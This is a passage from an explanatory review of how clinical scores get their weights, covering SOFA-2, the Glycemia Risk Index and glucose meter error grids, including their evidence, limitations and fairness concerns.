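| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale) | Below 6 | 3 to 5 |
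| Clotting (platelets, thousands per µL) | 20 or less | 50 or less |

A hypothetical patient on dialysis has a creatinine of 3 mg/dL and a platelet count of 40, and is receiving noradrenaline at 0.15 µg/kg/min. Everything else is normal. The old score would give two points for the kidneys, three for clotting and four for circulation, for a total of 9. SOFA-2 would give four, four and two, for a total of 10. The total rises by only one point, but circulation goes from the highest-scoring of the three systems to the lowest.

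The new cut-offs spread patients more evenly. Only 0.9% of patients had two points for circulation under the old score, compared with 8.9% under SOFA-2. The panel also added alternative ways to score patients in hospitals that lack certain tests or treatments, as Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*. For instance, if drugs for low blood pressure are unavailable, staff can grade the circulation by blood pressure alone.

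SOFA-2 includes neither a gut score nor an immune score. The experts thought the gut belonged, but analysts could test the proposed gut score only in Austria, where it showed no association with death among 406,469 patients. White blood cell counts did predict death, with higher risk at both very low and very high counts, but the panel decided that the immune score lacked content validity. In practice, a new component needed both content validity and an association with death, despite the rule that content came first. That is a demanding standard for a score whose designers say they are describing illness, and it means that SOFA-2 still leaves out the gut, which two expert groups, three decades apart, considered important.

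### SOFA-2 beside the old score

SOFA-2 predicts death about as well as the original SOFA. Ranzani and colleagues pooled the results from five data sets and found a c-statistic of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. They say that better prediction was not necessarily the aim. In the American data, 49% of patients had the same total on both scores, 40% had a lower total on SOFA-2 and 11% had a higher one.

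Studies published in 2026 mostly agree that the difference is small but disagree about who benefits. Helleberg and colleagues found 0.81 for SOFA-2 and 0.80 for the original on the first day, and no significant difference from the second day on. A Chinese study, *External Validation of SOFA 2 Score* (2026), found that SOFA-2 had better discrimination and varied less between hospitals' data sets. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, studied 11,892 sepsis patients who needed drugs to support their circulation. The two total scores performed almost the same in these patients, at 0.731 and 0.732, and the new circulation grade ranked patients slightly worse than the old one.

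A Japanese study by Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, suggests why. It matched patients who had identical SOFA-2 totals. Of those whose old score was at least two points higher, 9.0% died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% of those whose old score was at least two points lower. Half of the first group were on noradrenaline, compared with only 4.8% of the second. SOFA-2 gives fewer points for low doses of that drug, and this seems to have lost some information. SOFA-2 gained information elsewhere, because among patients matched on the old score, those with higher SOFA-2 scores died more often. Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026), in *SOFA-2 reclassification*, objects that the data needed for the two scores were not equally available in this study. Missing measurements could therefore explain some of the disagreement between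 the scores.

Researchers also apply the new rules differently. *Does the SOFA-2 score improve mortality prediction compared to SOFA-1* reports a c-statistic of 0.829 for SOFA-2 in a large Boston database. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, got 0.77 from the same database. They had to choose which drugs counted as treatment for delirium. They also describe giving maximum lung points for breathing support, whereas the published table requires low oxygen as well. Choices like these could explain the difference between the two results, which is several times larger than the difference between the old score and the new.

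Doctors use SOFA to define sepsis as well as to predict outcomes, so revising the score can change which patients count as having sepsis. In a comparison by Zhao, Cui and Liu, 45.5% of patients had sepsis by the old score and 49.0% by the new one. MDCalc's *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, an online calculator, warns users that the new version should not yet replace the original.

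### SOFA and the rationing of ventilators

By the time COVID-19 threatened to fill intensive care units in 2020, many American states and hospitals also planned to rank patients by SOFA score if they had to ration ventilators. New York's 2015 guidelines, for instance, gave the lowest priority to patients with a score above 11. A decent argument for this was that a doctor choosing between two patients may be swayed by prejudice or a persuasive family, while a published score applies the same rule to everyone.

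But rationing requires an accurate forecast of who will survive, and SOFA was not designed to provide one. The score predicts survival least accurately among the very ill patients whom such a rule would turn away. Among Swedish patients with an original SOFA score of 10 or more, the c-statistic was only 0.64 for the original score and 0.62 for SOFA-2. More than half of these patients were alive after 30 days.

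Rationing also makes calibration a question of fairness. Suppose 30% of white patients with a score of 12 die, but only 20% of Black patients with the same score. The score might still rank patients well within each group. But a cut-off at 11 would deny ventilators to everyone with a score of 12, even though the Black patients among them were more likely to survive.

In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), which covered more than 110,000 patients at 27 American hospitals, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA erred in this direction for Black patients, overestimating their deaths. One plausible reason is that chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. SOFA does not separate long-standing organ damage from new damage, so more Black patients arrive with points that have little to do with their present illness. SOFA-2 may make this worse, because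 it gives four points for dialysis even if the patient has been on it for years.

Ellen and colleagues have since tested SOFA-2 on 64,015 patients at the Boston hospital. Discrimination did not differ significantly between patients recorded as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and calibration differed only modestly. The differences by age were much larger. The c-statistic fell from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those 75 and over, and at a score of 10, 19.3% of the younger group died, compared with 24.5% of the older group. The result on race is reassuring, but it comes from one hospital and leaves out many of the patients who died, because 14.3% of patients had no recorded race. Their death rate was 14.1%, almost double the overall rate, and SOFA-2 substantially underestimated it.

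## Weights recovered from clinicians' rankings: the Glycemia Risk Index

The panels behind APACHE II and SOFA assigned points to each abnormality directly. Developers can instead show clinicians whole cases, ask them to rank the cases from best to worst, and calculate the weights that come closest to reproducing the rankings. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this method in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia* to build a score of glucose control that runs from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

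The GRI is for people with diabetes who wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that records glucose every few minutes. At one reading every five minutes, it collects about 4,000 in two weeks. Clinicians usually look at a one-page summary called the Ambulatory Glucose Profile, which combines the 14 days into one curve and lists seven numbers. Five are the percentages of time spent in the very low, low, target, high and very high glucose ranges. The other two are mean glucose and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

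These numbers are hard to weigh against each other because they are linked. The five percentages add up to 100, so any four determine the fifth. Treatment links them too, since more insulin reduces high glucose but can cause low glucose. Low glucose can make a patient confused or unconscious within minutes, while high glucose damages blood vessels over years.

Many clinicians simplify the task by looking mainly at time in range, the percentage of time a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). But a patient with 70% time in range may have spent the other 30% slightly too high or dangerously low. In the records that Klonoff and colleagues used, the correlation between time in range and total time below range was 0.01, so knowing the first would barely have helped a clinician estimate the second.

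*The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* (Williams, Rand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 CGM metrics, including GRADE, an earlier composite index. GRADE's developers asked 50 diabetes professionals to rate the risk of 40 glucose concentrations, then fitted a curve to the answers. Rating single values doesn't require clinicians to decide whether a patient with a few lows is worse off than one with many highs, as ranking whole records does.

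### Fifteen records per clinician

The developers collected 14-day records from 225 adults on insulin who had taken part in four clinical trials. About a quarter had type 2 diabetes and injected insulin several times a day. The rest had type 1 diabetes and were split equally among those using injections, an insulin pump, and a pump that adjusts the dose automatically. The developers then recruited 330 clinicians from six continents who said they reviewed at least 20 CGM records a month.

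Nobody can reliably rank 225 records. In a pretest, the developers found that a clinician could compare five at a time, so they used an incomplete block design, in which each clinician sees only small groups of records. Such a design is balanced if every pair of records appears together in the same number of groups.

For example, seven records, A to G, can form seven groups of three: ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Each record appears in three groups. Although no judge sees more than three records at a time, the groups together cover each of the 21 pairs exactly once.

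Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (2022) reports that each clinician ranked 15 records, which makes three groups of five. The totals agree, since 330 clinicians ranking 15 records each and 225 records ranked 22 times each both give 4,950 rankings.

Klonoff and colleagues also write that every record was compared with every other record twice, but this cannot be true of all 225. Each record appeared in 22 groups of five, which gives 88 comparisons, but comparing it twice with each of the 224 others would take 112 groups. The claim could be true within a set of 45 records, because 22 × 4 = 2 × 44. Since 225 is five times 45, the developers probably divided the records into five sets and balanced the comparisons within each.

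Clinicians ranked five records at a time from 0 to 4. If 0 is the best, a record's rank is the number of other records in the group that the clinician considered better. In a balanced set, a record with an average rank of 3 was therefore judged worse in 66 of its 88 comparisons.

Ranks from different sets are harder to compare, because a mediocre record ranks high in a set of poor ones. If the developers drew the sets at random and never mixed records between them, a record from the middle of the 225 would typically rank about seven percentile points too high or too low by chance. They could have reduced this error by spreading the four types of patient evenly across the sets or by including some groups that mixed records from different sets. The article leaves the details of the design, and of how well the clinicians agreed, to a supplement.

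### From ranks to a formula

The developers sorted all 225 records by average rank and converted their positions to percentiles, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. They then looked for a formula to predict a record's percentile from the seven numbers in the standard summary.

The researchers first checked which of the seven measurements largely overlapped. Principal component analysis, which finds groups of measurements that vary together, produced two groups. One contained time very low, time low and the coefficient of variation, and the other time high, time very high, time in range and mean glucose.

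Repeated tests on held-out parts of the data suggested that four numbers were enough. The developers dropped time in range because it largely mirrored time very high (r = −0.91), which several selection methods ranked above it. Mean glucose ranked as the least important in most of those methods. The developers removed the coefficient of variation partly because the remaining four numbers accounted for about 93% of its variation. They also thought that time low and time very low gave clinicians clearer guidance on treatment, so judgment also affected the choice of components.

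Linear regression supplied the weights, by finding the values that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual percentiles as small as possible. In the first regression, the weight for time low was about 0.8 of the weight for time very low, and the weight for time high was about half of that for time very high. The developers fixed these ratios, which gave them one subtotal for hypoglycaemia (low glucose) and one for hyperglycaemia (high glucose). A second regression gave the subtotals weights of 3.0 and 1.6. Multiplied out, the formula is

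GRI = 3.0 × VLow + 2.4 × Low + 1.6 × VHigh + 0.8 × High

where each term is a percentage of time and any result above 100 counts as 100. The last column below works through an example from the article:

| Range | Glucose (mg/dL) | Points for 1% of the time | Points for one hour a day | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (VLow) | Below 54 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 5% gives 15 |
| Low | 54 to below 70 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 10% gives 24 |
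| Target | 70 to 180 | 0 | 0 | 50% gives 0 |
| High | Above 180, up to 250 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 20% gives 16 |
| Very high (VHigh) | Above 250 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 15% gives 24 |
| **Total** | | | | **79** |

This patient spent more than twice as long above the target range as below it, but time above the range adds 40 points to the score and time below it adds 39.

Because the formula is a weighted sum, the ranges trade off at fixed rates. An hour a day in the low range always adds as much to the score as three hours in the high range. The four cut-offs also create steps, so a reading of 251 counts twice as much as one of 249 but the same as one of 400. Older measures such as the Low and High Blood Glucose Indices, which Boris Kovatchev and colleagues introduced in 1997, use a smooth curve. And because the score is capped at 100, a patient who spends 63% of the time above 250 mg/dL gets the same score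 as one who is always above it.

The weight for very low glucose has less evidence behind it than the others. Patients spent an average of only 1.2% of the time in that range, and in at least half of the records the figure rounded to zero. Very low and low readings also tend to occur in the same patients, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. The ratio of 0.8 might therefore mean that clinicians consider a glucose of 65 nearly as bad as one of 50, or that the records included too little very low glucose for their rankings to show otherwise.

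### Fit compared with time in range

The GRI accounted for 90.4% of the variance in the clinicians' percentiles, compared with 82.4% for time in range alone. Its typical error was 9.0 percentile points, versus 12.2 for time in range. Among records with about 50% time in range, the clinicians' percentiles ranged from 44 to 97, and much of this spread depended on whether glucose was low or high the rest of the time.

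Two patients with type 1 diabetes had nearly the same GRI, 76 and 75, despite different glucose patterns. The first was in range only 31% of the time but had no low readings. The second was in range 55% of the time but spent 8% of the time very low and 7% low. Those lows made up 15% of the second patient's time and contributed 41 of the 75 points.

Time in range can also worsen while the GRI improves. In a hypothetical case from the article, a change of treatment cuts time with very low glucose from 8% to 3% and time with low glucose from 10% to 4%, but high glucose becomes more common. Time in range falls from 46% to 40%, while the GRI improves from 90 to 75.

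Two existing measures together gave most of the GRI's gain in fit. The developers also tested a model that combined time in range with total time below range, and its R² of 0.889 closed about four-fifths of the gap between time in range alone and the GRI. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, an analysis of a trial of CGM in people with type 1 diabetes, similarly says that clinicians can often get a relatively good overview from time in range and time in hypoglycaemia. The developers reply that many clinicians would rather have a single number, and that the GRI's two subtotals are easier to plot together because higher values are worse for both.

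### Averaged opinions from one sample

The correlation between the GRI and the clinicians' percentiles was 0.95. The percentiles came from averages over 22 rankings, and averaging removes most individual disagreement, so the correlation does not show how closely the GRI agrees with individual clinicians.

Suppose each clinician's rankings correlate at 0.7 with a view that all of them share, and the rest is individual disagreement. An index that captured the shared view perfectly would then correlate at about 0.98 with the average of 22 clinicians' rankings, but at only 0.7 with any one clinician's. So an index can correlate at 0.95 with the average even when the clinicians disagree a lot.

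The clinicians were also told only to rank the records by the quality of glucose control, so some may have thought mainly of immediate danger and others of long-term harm, such as eye damage 20 years later. If they worked from the standard summaries, as the article suggests, they saw the same percentages that the regression later used, which may explain part of the good fit. However, the developers also ran a separate survey in which 80 experts divided each of the seven metrics into ten zones from worst to best. Replacing the raw numbers with these expert scales gave similar results, so using plain percentages probably did little harm.

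The scale depends on which records were in the sample. A record in the middle of the 225 is at the 50th percentile. If the developers had added 225 better records, the same record would have been at the 75th, even if the clinicians' judgment of it had stayed the same. The weights would also have changed, because the regression fits them to the percentiles.

A GRI of 50 means roughly average for the insulin users in four trials, not for everyone with diabetes. Other groups can score much lower. Torimoto, Okada and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Glycaemia Risk Index With Indices of Atherosclerosis*, calculated the GRI for 999 Japanese patients with type 2 diabetes, most of whom did not use insulin. Their median score was 16.4. More than half were in zone A (0 to 20), the first of the scale's five zones (A to E), which the developers meant for the best fifth of records.

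Percentiles also discard how much the records differ. If the five best records were almost identical and the five worst differed enormously, the steps between neighbours would still be the same size. A fall of ten GRI points therefore means that a patient has passed about a tenth of the original sample in the clinicians' opinion, but the reduction in harm can vary.

Klonoff and colleagues acknowledge that different clinicians might have produced different rankings, and that the index needs separate validation for children and pregnant women. They consider its most important limitation to be its reliance on clinicians' rankings rather than patient outcomes.

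### Later studies of vascular damage

The developers thought it highly likely that the GRI was related to long-term complications, because it correlated closely with time in range, which other researchers had already linked to complications. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on what the two measures have in common. A clinic that already uses time in range needs to know whether the GRI predicts anything that time in range does not.

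Time in range is a fairly high standard for comparison. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* describes an analysis by Lobo and colleagues of glucose curves reconstructed from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. The less time patients spent in range, the more their eye disease progressed. This relationship was about as strong as the one for HbA1c, the standard blood test for average glucose over the previous two to three months.

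Torimoto and colleagues examined the arteries of Japanese patients with no history of cardiovascular disease. Patients with a higher GRI had stiffer arteries, and ultrasound of the neck suggested that their artery walls contained more fatty, unstable tissue, though the walls were no thicker. The associations with stiffness and tissue type held after adjustment for HbA1c, age, blood pressure and other risk factors. A GRI 10 points higher was associated with a pulse wave about 32 cm/s faster, compared with an average speed of 1,706 cm/s. The researchers took all the measurements at the start of a longer study, so the results cannot show whether poor glucose control came before the damage. Their regressions also did not include time in range alongside the GRI.

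Zhao, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness*, did find thicker neck artery walls in patients with a higher GRI. They studied 450 hospital patients in China with type 2 diabetes, 257 of whom had walls at least 1.0 mm thick. The GRI distinguished these patients from the others with an area under the curve of 0.869, compared with 0.678 for time in range.

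That comparison was unfair to time in range, because the researchers used every value of the GRI but considered only whether time in range was below 70%. This cut-off identified only 41% of the patients with thick walls, though it cleared 95% of the others. A cut-off near 82% would have done much better, classifying about three-quarters of each group correctly according to the paper's quartiles. The GRI's best cut-off did only a little better than that, with 80% of the patients with thick walls and 79% of the others classified correctly.

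Inconsistencies in Zhao and colleagues' numbers are another reason for caution. They report an odds ratio of 7.2 for the quarter of patients with the highest GRI, but their table gives 7.2 as a regression coefficient, which would make the odds ratio more than 1,300. They also list a kidney filtration rate of 14 mL/min for at least half of the patients, which would indicate kidney failure, although the study excluded people with severe organ dysfunction.

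*The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) as a Biomarker for Subclinical Endothelial Dysfunction* (Di Martino, Angelino and colleagues, 2025) counted cells that help repair the lining of blood vessels in 132 adults with type 1 diabetes in Naples. People with a higher GRI had lower counts of three of the seven cell types, while HbA1c was not related to any. The counts did not fall steadily from the best GRI zone to the worst, and only ten people were in the best zone. So the GRI can detect something that HbA1c misses, but time in range might have detected it too.

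*Association between continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic control indices and urinary biomarkers* compared the GRI and time in range on more equal terms. Each extra GRI point was associated with 1.2% higher odds of raised albumin in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage, while each extra percentage point of time in range was associated with 1.5% lower odds. Both results were barely statistically significant, and neither measure was clearly better.

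The best evidence for the GRI as a predictor is a study, cited by Torimoto and colleagues, that followed 1,204 adults with type 2 diabetes and found that those with a higher GRI were more likely to develop diabetic eye disease. Following people over time rules out some explanations that a single measurement cannot. But the GRI is so closely tied to time in range that it would probably show this link even if its extra weights did not improve its predictions.

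Vascular damage may also be the wrong test for the GRI's most distinctive feature, its heavy weights for low glucose. *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c* compared people with type 1 diabetes who had advanced eye disease with those who did not. The first group spent a median of 54% of the time above range and the second 45%, but both groups spent 2% of the time below range. An index fitted to advanced eye disease would therefore probably give low glucose little weight, and would be a poor guide to whether a patient might soon lose consciousness. Clinicians had good reason to rank patients facing that danger as worse off, even though it has little to do with vascular damage.

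Predicting severe hypoglycaemia would be a better test of those weights. Williams and colleagues report that the older Low Blood Glucose Index does predict it. The vascular studies could not test the GRI this way. In the Japanese study, for instance, high glucose accounted for 77% of the GRI.

### The 2026 consensus report

A panel of CGM experts met in Burlingame, California, in October 2025 to decide how clinicians and researchers should use the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI). *Integrating the Glycemia Risk Index Into Clinical Practice and Research* (Umpierrez, Shah and Brady, 2026) reports that the panel unanimously recommended that CGM manufacturers and software developers add the GRI to their platforms for people who use insulin. The panel wanted more research before extending the recommendation to people who don't use insulin. It also saw the GRI as a reference for AI models meant to grade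 glucose records as clinicians would.

Restricting the GRI to insulin users fits the sample behind the formula. Torimoto and colleagues also warn that the GRI becomes less useful when time in range approaches 100%, as it often does in early type 2 diabetes. But much of the evidence on vascular damage comes from people who don't use insulin. Only 16% of the Japanese patients used it, and the Chinese patients had taken no glucose-lowering drugs for at least three months.

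A unanimous panel is also weaker evidence than it sounds, especially when its members have worked on what they are judging. Umpierrez and Shah both co-wrote the original GRI article. The panel's recommendation makes the score easier to obtain but adds no information about whether the weights are right.

Clinicians have good reason to use the GRI to decide which patients' records to examine more closely. Anne Peters, a diabetes specialist and co-author of the original article, told Healio that the GRI makes sense to primary care colleagues who want a simple way to interpret CGM data, and that it could help identify patients who need extra attention. A mistake at this stage usually wastes a few minutes, because a clinician then looks at the full record.

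Klonoff and colleagues also suggest using the index to develop algorithms for automated insulin delivery, where the exact weights matter much more. A pump programmed to minimise the GRI would allow almost three extra hours of high glucose to prevent one hour of low glucose. The developers inferred that trade-off from how the clinicians ranked 225 other patients, though the clinicians never said they would accept it.

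Williams and colleagues, including Klonoff, describe the GRI as secondary, for now, to more widely endorsed measures such as time in range. They also note that it ignores the time of day. An hour of low glucose adds ten points whether at lunch or at three in the morning, but a clinician would need to know which before changing the patient's insulin.

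## Rating the harm of a wrong reading: glucose error grids

The Glycemia Risk Index treats a patient's glucose readings as correct and summarises how good or bad they are. Diabetes specialists have also tried to measure the harm a patient may suffer from a wrong reading, using a chart called an error grid. The horizontal axis shows the true glucose, the vertical axis shows the meter's reading, and each point on the chart has a level of clinical risk. To test a meter, researchers take paired readings from the meter and a laboratory instrument, plot them and count how many fall at each risk level.

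### Three errors of 40 mg/dL

Suppose a meter is wrong by 40 mg/dL on three occasions. The last column gives the zone on the oldest error grid, where A is accurate and E is the most dangerous.

| True glucose | Reading | What the patient does | What the patient needed | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 300 | Takes insulin | Slightly less insulin | A |
| 100 | 60 | Takes sugar | Nothing | B |
| 60 | 100 | Nothing | Sugar | D |

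The first error barely changes the treatment, the second leads to an unnecessary snack, and the third leaves dangerously low glucose untreated. The second and third rows contain the same two numbers, but the harm depends on which one is the true glucose level.

Expressing errors as percentages doesn't solve the problem. A reading that is 30% too high falls in zone D if the true value is 60, but in zone B if it is 300. The usual summary of a meter's accuracy, the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), averages such percentages and doesn't account for the direction of each error or the glucose level at which it occurs.

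An error grid instead bases the risk on what someone would do after seeing the reading. In *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*, Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014) point out that even a very inaccurate reading only occasionally leads to the wrong treatment, because the user's experience and circumstances also affect the decision. Computer simulations can estimate how meter errors affect glucose control, and in those the paper cites, most measures of control began to worsen at a permitted error between 10% and 15%. But Kovatchev and colleagues consider the combined opinion of practising clinicians the best way to assess the risk.

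### The Clarke and Parkes grids

William Clarke and four colleagues published the first error grid in 1987, using their own rules about which readings should lead to treatment. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes the grid's five zones. Readings in zone A are within 20% of the true value. Those in zone B are further off but would not lead to the wrong treatment. An error in zone C leads to unnecessary treatment. In zone D, the meter fails to show high or low glucose that needs attention. In zone E, it shows high glucose when glucose is low, or the reverse, so the patient may do the opposite of what is needed.

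These rules produce some strange borders between zones. The grid also puts a reading in zone A if it and the true value are both below 70, since the patient would take sugar either way. If the true glucose is 50, a reading of 69 is therefore in zone A and a reading of 71 is in zone D. That 2 mg/dL difference moves the reading from the safest zone to the second most dangerous, even though it is far smaller than the errors the grid allows elsewhere.

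In *A new consensus error grid to evaluate the clinical significance of inaccuracies* (2000), Parkes, Slatin and colleagues replaced the small group's rules with a survey of 100 diabetes experts, who assigned errors to five risk categories. The categories combine a change in treatment with its likely result. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* describes four of them: an error in zone B changes what the patient does but has little or no effect on the outcome, one in zone C is likely to affect the outcome, one in zone D could carry significant risk, and one in zone E could be dangerous.

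The experts' answers produced separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, according to *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, people with type 2 diabetes can tolerate larger errors. The new zones are nested, so a reading that crosses a border moves only to the next zone. That removed the jump from A to D, but all errors within a zone still count equally, and crossing a border still changes the rating by a whole category.

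The judgments were also older than the publication date suggests. *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver* dates the grid to June 1994, before modern insulin analogues were available. Because an error grid depends on what people do about a reading, it can become outdated when treatment changes, even if the meters stay the same.

### How 206 clinicians produced 337,561 risk values

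The Diabetes Technology Society, an American non-profit, developed the Surveillance Error Grid with representatives of regulators, medical societies and industry. They intended it for checking glucose meters already on sale. Kovatchev and colleagues describe how the developers collected and combined the ratings.

Each of 206 clinicians considered two of four invented patients, two with type 1 diabetes and two with type 2. This gave 412 responses, between 101 and 105 for each patient. The clinicians first divided the glucose scale into five ranges according to the action required:

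- emergency treatment for low glucose
- sugar by mouth
- no action
- insulin, or exercise and less food
- emergency treatment for high glucose

They then rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), the risk of acting on a reading in one range when the true glucose was in another. The true value and the reading each had five possible ranges, which made 25 combinations, so a clinician could describe a whole grid with four cut-offs and at most 25 ratings instead of judging thousands of separate errors.

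One clinician's grid consists of rectangles with sharp edges. The developers averaged all 412 responses for every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600, which gave 581 × 581 = 337,561 risk values. Averaging blurred the edges because clinicians had put their cut-offs in different places.

For example, suppose the true glucose is 60 and four clinicians agree that the patient needs sugar. All four rate the risk of not taking it as 2, but they would stop recommending sugar at readings of 65, 70, 75 and 80, respectively. At a reading of 68, only the first clinician would fail to recommend sugar, so the average risk is 0.5. It rises to 1.0 at a reading of 72, to 1.5 at 77 and to 2.0 at 85. With 412 responses instead of four, the average rises in tiny steps.

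Each clinician in this example described a sudden jump, so the smooth slope comes entirely from their disagreement. The average is defensible as the expected risk for a patient whose clinician is picked at random from the survey. But like the median weight from a Delphi panel, it does not show whether the clinicians agreed.

### Differences between groups of raters

*The surveillance error grid* (2014) reports that the cut-offs for action were consistent across the four patients, regardless of diabetes type or insulin use. The developers therefore produced a single grid, whereas Parkes and colleagues had needed two. Responses did not differ significantly between clinicians who treated adults and those who treated children, or among four types of clinician. American clinicians set slightly different risk borders from clinicians elsewhere, but the panel decided the differences were too small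 to justify separate grids.

This is reassuring, though a survey of 206 people split into four professional groups could easily miss a modest difference. *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver* also mentions 28 non-clinicians. Their answers did not affect the averages, because all 412 responses came from the 206 clinicians, who rated two patients each. The grid therefore reflects only clinicians' views of the risk, although people with diabetes usually act on their readings without a clinician present.

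Children with congenital hyperinsulinism need a different grid because they produce too much insulin, which makes low glucose their main danger. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* surveyed specialists at British centres for the disease with a questionnaire like that of Parkes and colleagues, and averaged their answers for 10,000 pairs of glucose values between 0 and 10 mmol/L (180 mg/dL). Most borders were horizontal or vertical, as one would expect if risk changes mainly where a value crosses a treatment threshold. Newborns have no error grid of their own, and *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* warns that existing grids may misjudge how accurate meters for newborns need to be.

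### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

The international standard for meters, ISO 15197:2013, requires 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the true value when glucose is below 100, and within 15% when it is higher. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a meter that just met this requirement, and 3.2% of its readings fell outside the grid's no-risk zone, where the average rating is 0.5 or less. They suggested treating a meter with 3.2% or more of its readings outside this zone as insufficiently accurate. The percentage depends on how the errors are distributed, so a real meter can meet one standard and fail the other.

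The grid can also show that a consistent error is harmless. In one experiment, heat and humidity made test strips read too high in 159 of 160 comparisons with unstressed strips, but every reading stayed in the no-risk zone. In a test of three hospital meters, about 7% of the readings from two of them carried some risk, and 20.5% from the third did. The third meter's risky readings were mostly too high, which can cause hypoglycaemia if staff give too much insulin or miss low glucose.

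When the society tested 18 meters on sale in the United States, however, it did not use the grid to decide which passed. Klonoff, Lias and colleagues report in *Click Here for Software to Determine a Surveillance Error Grid* that only six received the society's seal of approval. The meter manufacturer Abbott funded the project. To pass, a meter needed enough readings within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the reference value in each of three studies. A reading just outside those limits counted against a meter as much as one that missed dangerously low glucose.

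Developers of prediction models have used the grid more directly. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* scores a neural network's glucose predictions by their average risk:

SE = (1/T) × Σ e(yₜ, ŷₜ)

Here T is the number of predictions, yₜ is the true glucose at time t, ŷₜ is the prediction, and e is the risk from 0 to 4 that the grid assigns to the pair. The researchers interpolate for predictions that fall between the grid's whole numbers. They can thus use clinicians' ratings of a few combinations to score any number of machine predictions.

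But an average can hide rare, extreme errors. A model with a risk of 0.2 on every prediction gets the same score as one with no risk on 95% of its predictions and extreme risk on the other 5%. Kovatchev and colleagues recommend that regulators treat any meter reading in the "great" or "extreme" risk range as a failure and examine it carefully, a rule that would also catch the second model.

### The 2024 grid and its straight borders

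The society revised the grid in 2024, partly because more people were using CGMs. In *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues describe how 89 experts smoothed the borders of the Surveillance Error Grid into straight lines and defined five zones, A to E, for both meters and CGMs. In data from 18 meters, 2.6% of the readings moved between zones A and B, equally in both directions, so the total in zone A hardly changed.

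The new grid is easier to use but less detailed than the 2014 version. A reading near the edge of zone A again counts the same as a perfect one, and a tiny change can move it to zone B. The zones still follow one another in order, so a tiny change can't move a reading straight from A to D, as it could on the 1987 grid.

CGMs also show whether glucose is rising or falling, which can change the right response. A patient at 80 mg/dL may need nothing if glucose is steady but may need sugar if it is falling fast. The experts therefore added a separate table that compares the trend shown on the device with the true trend and assigns the error to one of five risk categories.

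A high percentage of readings in the safer zones can still hide large errors. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery* reports that more than 98% of CGM readings fell within the low to moderate risk ranges of the new grid at each stage of the study. More than 99.2% fell within the acceptable ranges of the Parkes and Clarke grids. Yet 95% of the differences from the reference were expected to fall between −46% and +35%. Many large errors do little harm under the grids' assumptions, but a device's percentage can also be high because the acceptable zones are wide.

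### Risk curves for single glucose values

Other measures assign a risk to the glucose value itself. *From data to insights* (Cichosz, Hangaard and colleagues, 2025) presents software that calculates several of them from CGM data, including Kovatchev's Low and High Blood Glucose Indices and GRADE. These measures treat each reading as correct, so they don't need the reference value that an error grid compares it with.

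Kovatchev's indices come largely from a formula. For a glucose value G in mg/dL, it first calculates

f = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

The risk is then 10 × f², which is lowest at about 112.5 mg/dL. The low index averages the risks of readings below that point, counting all others as zero, and the high index does the same for readings above it. Kovatchev and colleagues chose the constants to make the scale symmetrical, with equal risks at 70 and 180 and a risk of 100 at both 20 and 600. Treating the two readings in each pair as equally risky was a judgment, and they did not survey clinicians to obtain the curve.

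GRADE's curve does come from professionals' ratings. With G in mmol/L, it is

GRADE = 425 × [log₁₀(log₁₀ G) + 0.16]²

with a maximum of 50. The software also reports how much of a patient's total comes from low, normal and high glucose. The two curves use different scales, so the comparison that matters in this table is between the rows:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev's risk | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
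| 50 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 20.2 |

Kovatchev's formula assigns equal risk to glucose readings of 50 and 250 mg/dL, while GRADE assigns more risk to 250. The GRI reverses GRADE's order, giving a reading of 50 nearly twice the weight of one just above 250, although both scores are based on professionals' judgments.

The two groups answered different questions, since one rated single concentrations and the other ranked two weeks of readings. GRADE's developers also had to choose a shape for their curve, which may have fit the ratings better at some concentrations than at others. The conflict could therefore come from the raters, the questions they were asked or the formula. An evaluator who wants to use either measure as a standard would need the original ratings to find out which.

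## Weights from trade-offs between length and quality of life

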